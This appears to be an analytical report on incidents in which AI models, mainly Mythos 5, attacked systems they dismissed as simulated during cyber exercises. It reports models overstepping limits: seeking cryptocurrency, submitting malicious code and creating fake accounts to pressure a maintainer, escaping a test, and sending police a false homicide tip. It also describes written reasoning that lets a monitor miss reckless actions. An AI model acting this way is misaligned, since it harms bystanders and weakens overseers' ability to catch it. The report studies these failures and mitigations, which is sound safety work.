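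Mythos 5 can be called reckless even if it is unclear what the model believed. Even a 5% chance of attacking bystanders is a strong reason to check first, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. It also looked for cryptocurrency to spend, which is unlikely to be part of any exercise.

Tools that read a model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. They found signs that the environment was real at 19% of the points where Mythos 5 called it simulated. These tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

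"Misaligned" here means that Mythos 5 pursued the goal it had been given with too little regard for anyone affected. The word does not imply a secret aim, since the model tried throughout to capture the flag and did not hide its actions.

The model's written reasoning could also have made a safety check less effective. A monitor built partly to catch reckless behaviour flagged only about 1% of the actions when the researchers ran the transcript through it, but about half when they removed the reasoning.

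### Four explanations

| Explanation | What the model should do as signs of reality grow | Where else it should behave this way |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief taken from the instructions | Stop | Only where the instructions are false |
| An expectation learned from simulated exercises | Stop, but late | Wherever the task resembles training |
| Reasoning bent to suit the task | Find new reasons to call the target simulated | Wherever stopping means failing |
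| Indifference to whether the target is real | Carry on | Even where it accepts that the target is real |

The false statement about internet access probably started the problem, since it gave the models a reason to discount what they saw. But a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the models internet access, shows that Mythos 5 could behave in much the same way without the false statement. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

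*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. AISI's instructions also had a weakness, because nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online, as the legal news service Out-Law reported.

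Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so a model could learn to expect everything in a task to be fake. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying, correctly, that it was in a simulation. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, much like the exercises in which the target had disappeared.

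This explanation is plausible, but the amount of such behaviour in training doesn't match the amount in tests very well. In one group of computer tasks, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it. The newer Claude Opus 5 had a higher rate late in training, 0.21%, yet it showed much less biased reasoning in tests than Mythos 5 did.

The research model provides good evidence that biased reasoning can lead a model to treat a real system as simulated. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from its long deliberation to be signs of a real system, while the model itself had judged only 31% that way. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence, it left the real systems alone but always went looking for other targets that might be simulated. When they told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every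 time within four turns of finding its target dead. The pressure to finish was evidently an important part of the cause.

The research model also admitted to bias when asked, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had described the biased pattern in their question.

Partial indifference fits the record better than complete indifference, because plain statements that the situation was real stopped both Mythos 5 and the research model. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Their work also provides a check from outside Anthropic, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the original incidents.

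No single explanation covers all the cases. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about whether it had permission but ignored evidence that the systems were real, which is consistent with it assuming, without checking, that everything it could reach was in scope. For the research model, the best supported explanation is a false belief that the instructions encouraged and the drive to finish sustained. For Mythos 5, it is motivated reasoning and a willingness to act while real harm was still possible. Models can ignore signs that an input is unusual for many reasons, but in these cases the signs they dismissed were usually the ones that would have meant stopping.

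### What the cases show about training

The prompt described the exercise as a simulation, so a model could have reached the same false conclusion without learning it in training. These incidents are therefore much weaker evidence that models carry structure over from training than the experiments in which researchers controlled the training data. A proper test would run the same exercise without mentioning simulation in the prompt, and compare models trained on simulated tasks with models that were not. AISI's test made no false statement about internet access, but it was still recognisably an exercise.

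Anthropic has shown that training affects how biased the model's reasoning is. It took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through reinforcement learning and trained a second version from it, with more impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Such tasks teach a model to stop when it is blocked, whether or not its surroundings are real, so the improvement doesn't show that the bias came from a learned expectation of being in a simulation.

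Another possible cause is training that rewards success by any means. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Anthropic models tested in it carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks where cheating was possible did so in 38% of runs.

Progress with newer models is difficult to measure because safe tests have to be simulated. In a re-creation of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. Such a test can show that a model is willing to do harm when it thinks nothing is real, but not whether it would mistake a real system for a simulation.

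Two other disclosures add little about what models assume, because getting past a barrier doesn't show what a model thinks is on the other side. OpenAI's models got out of their test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open.

In the second case, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and entering personal data but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model may have treated a real form as practice, or it may not have considered who would read the message, and the tip itself is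 consistent with either explanation.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the model turns out to have internet access. Later incidents would also be easier to interpret, because if a model mistook real systems for simulated ones, a false statement about its internet access could not have caused the mistake.
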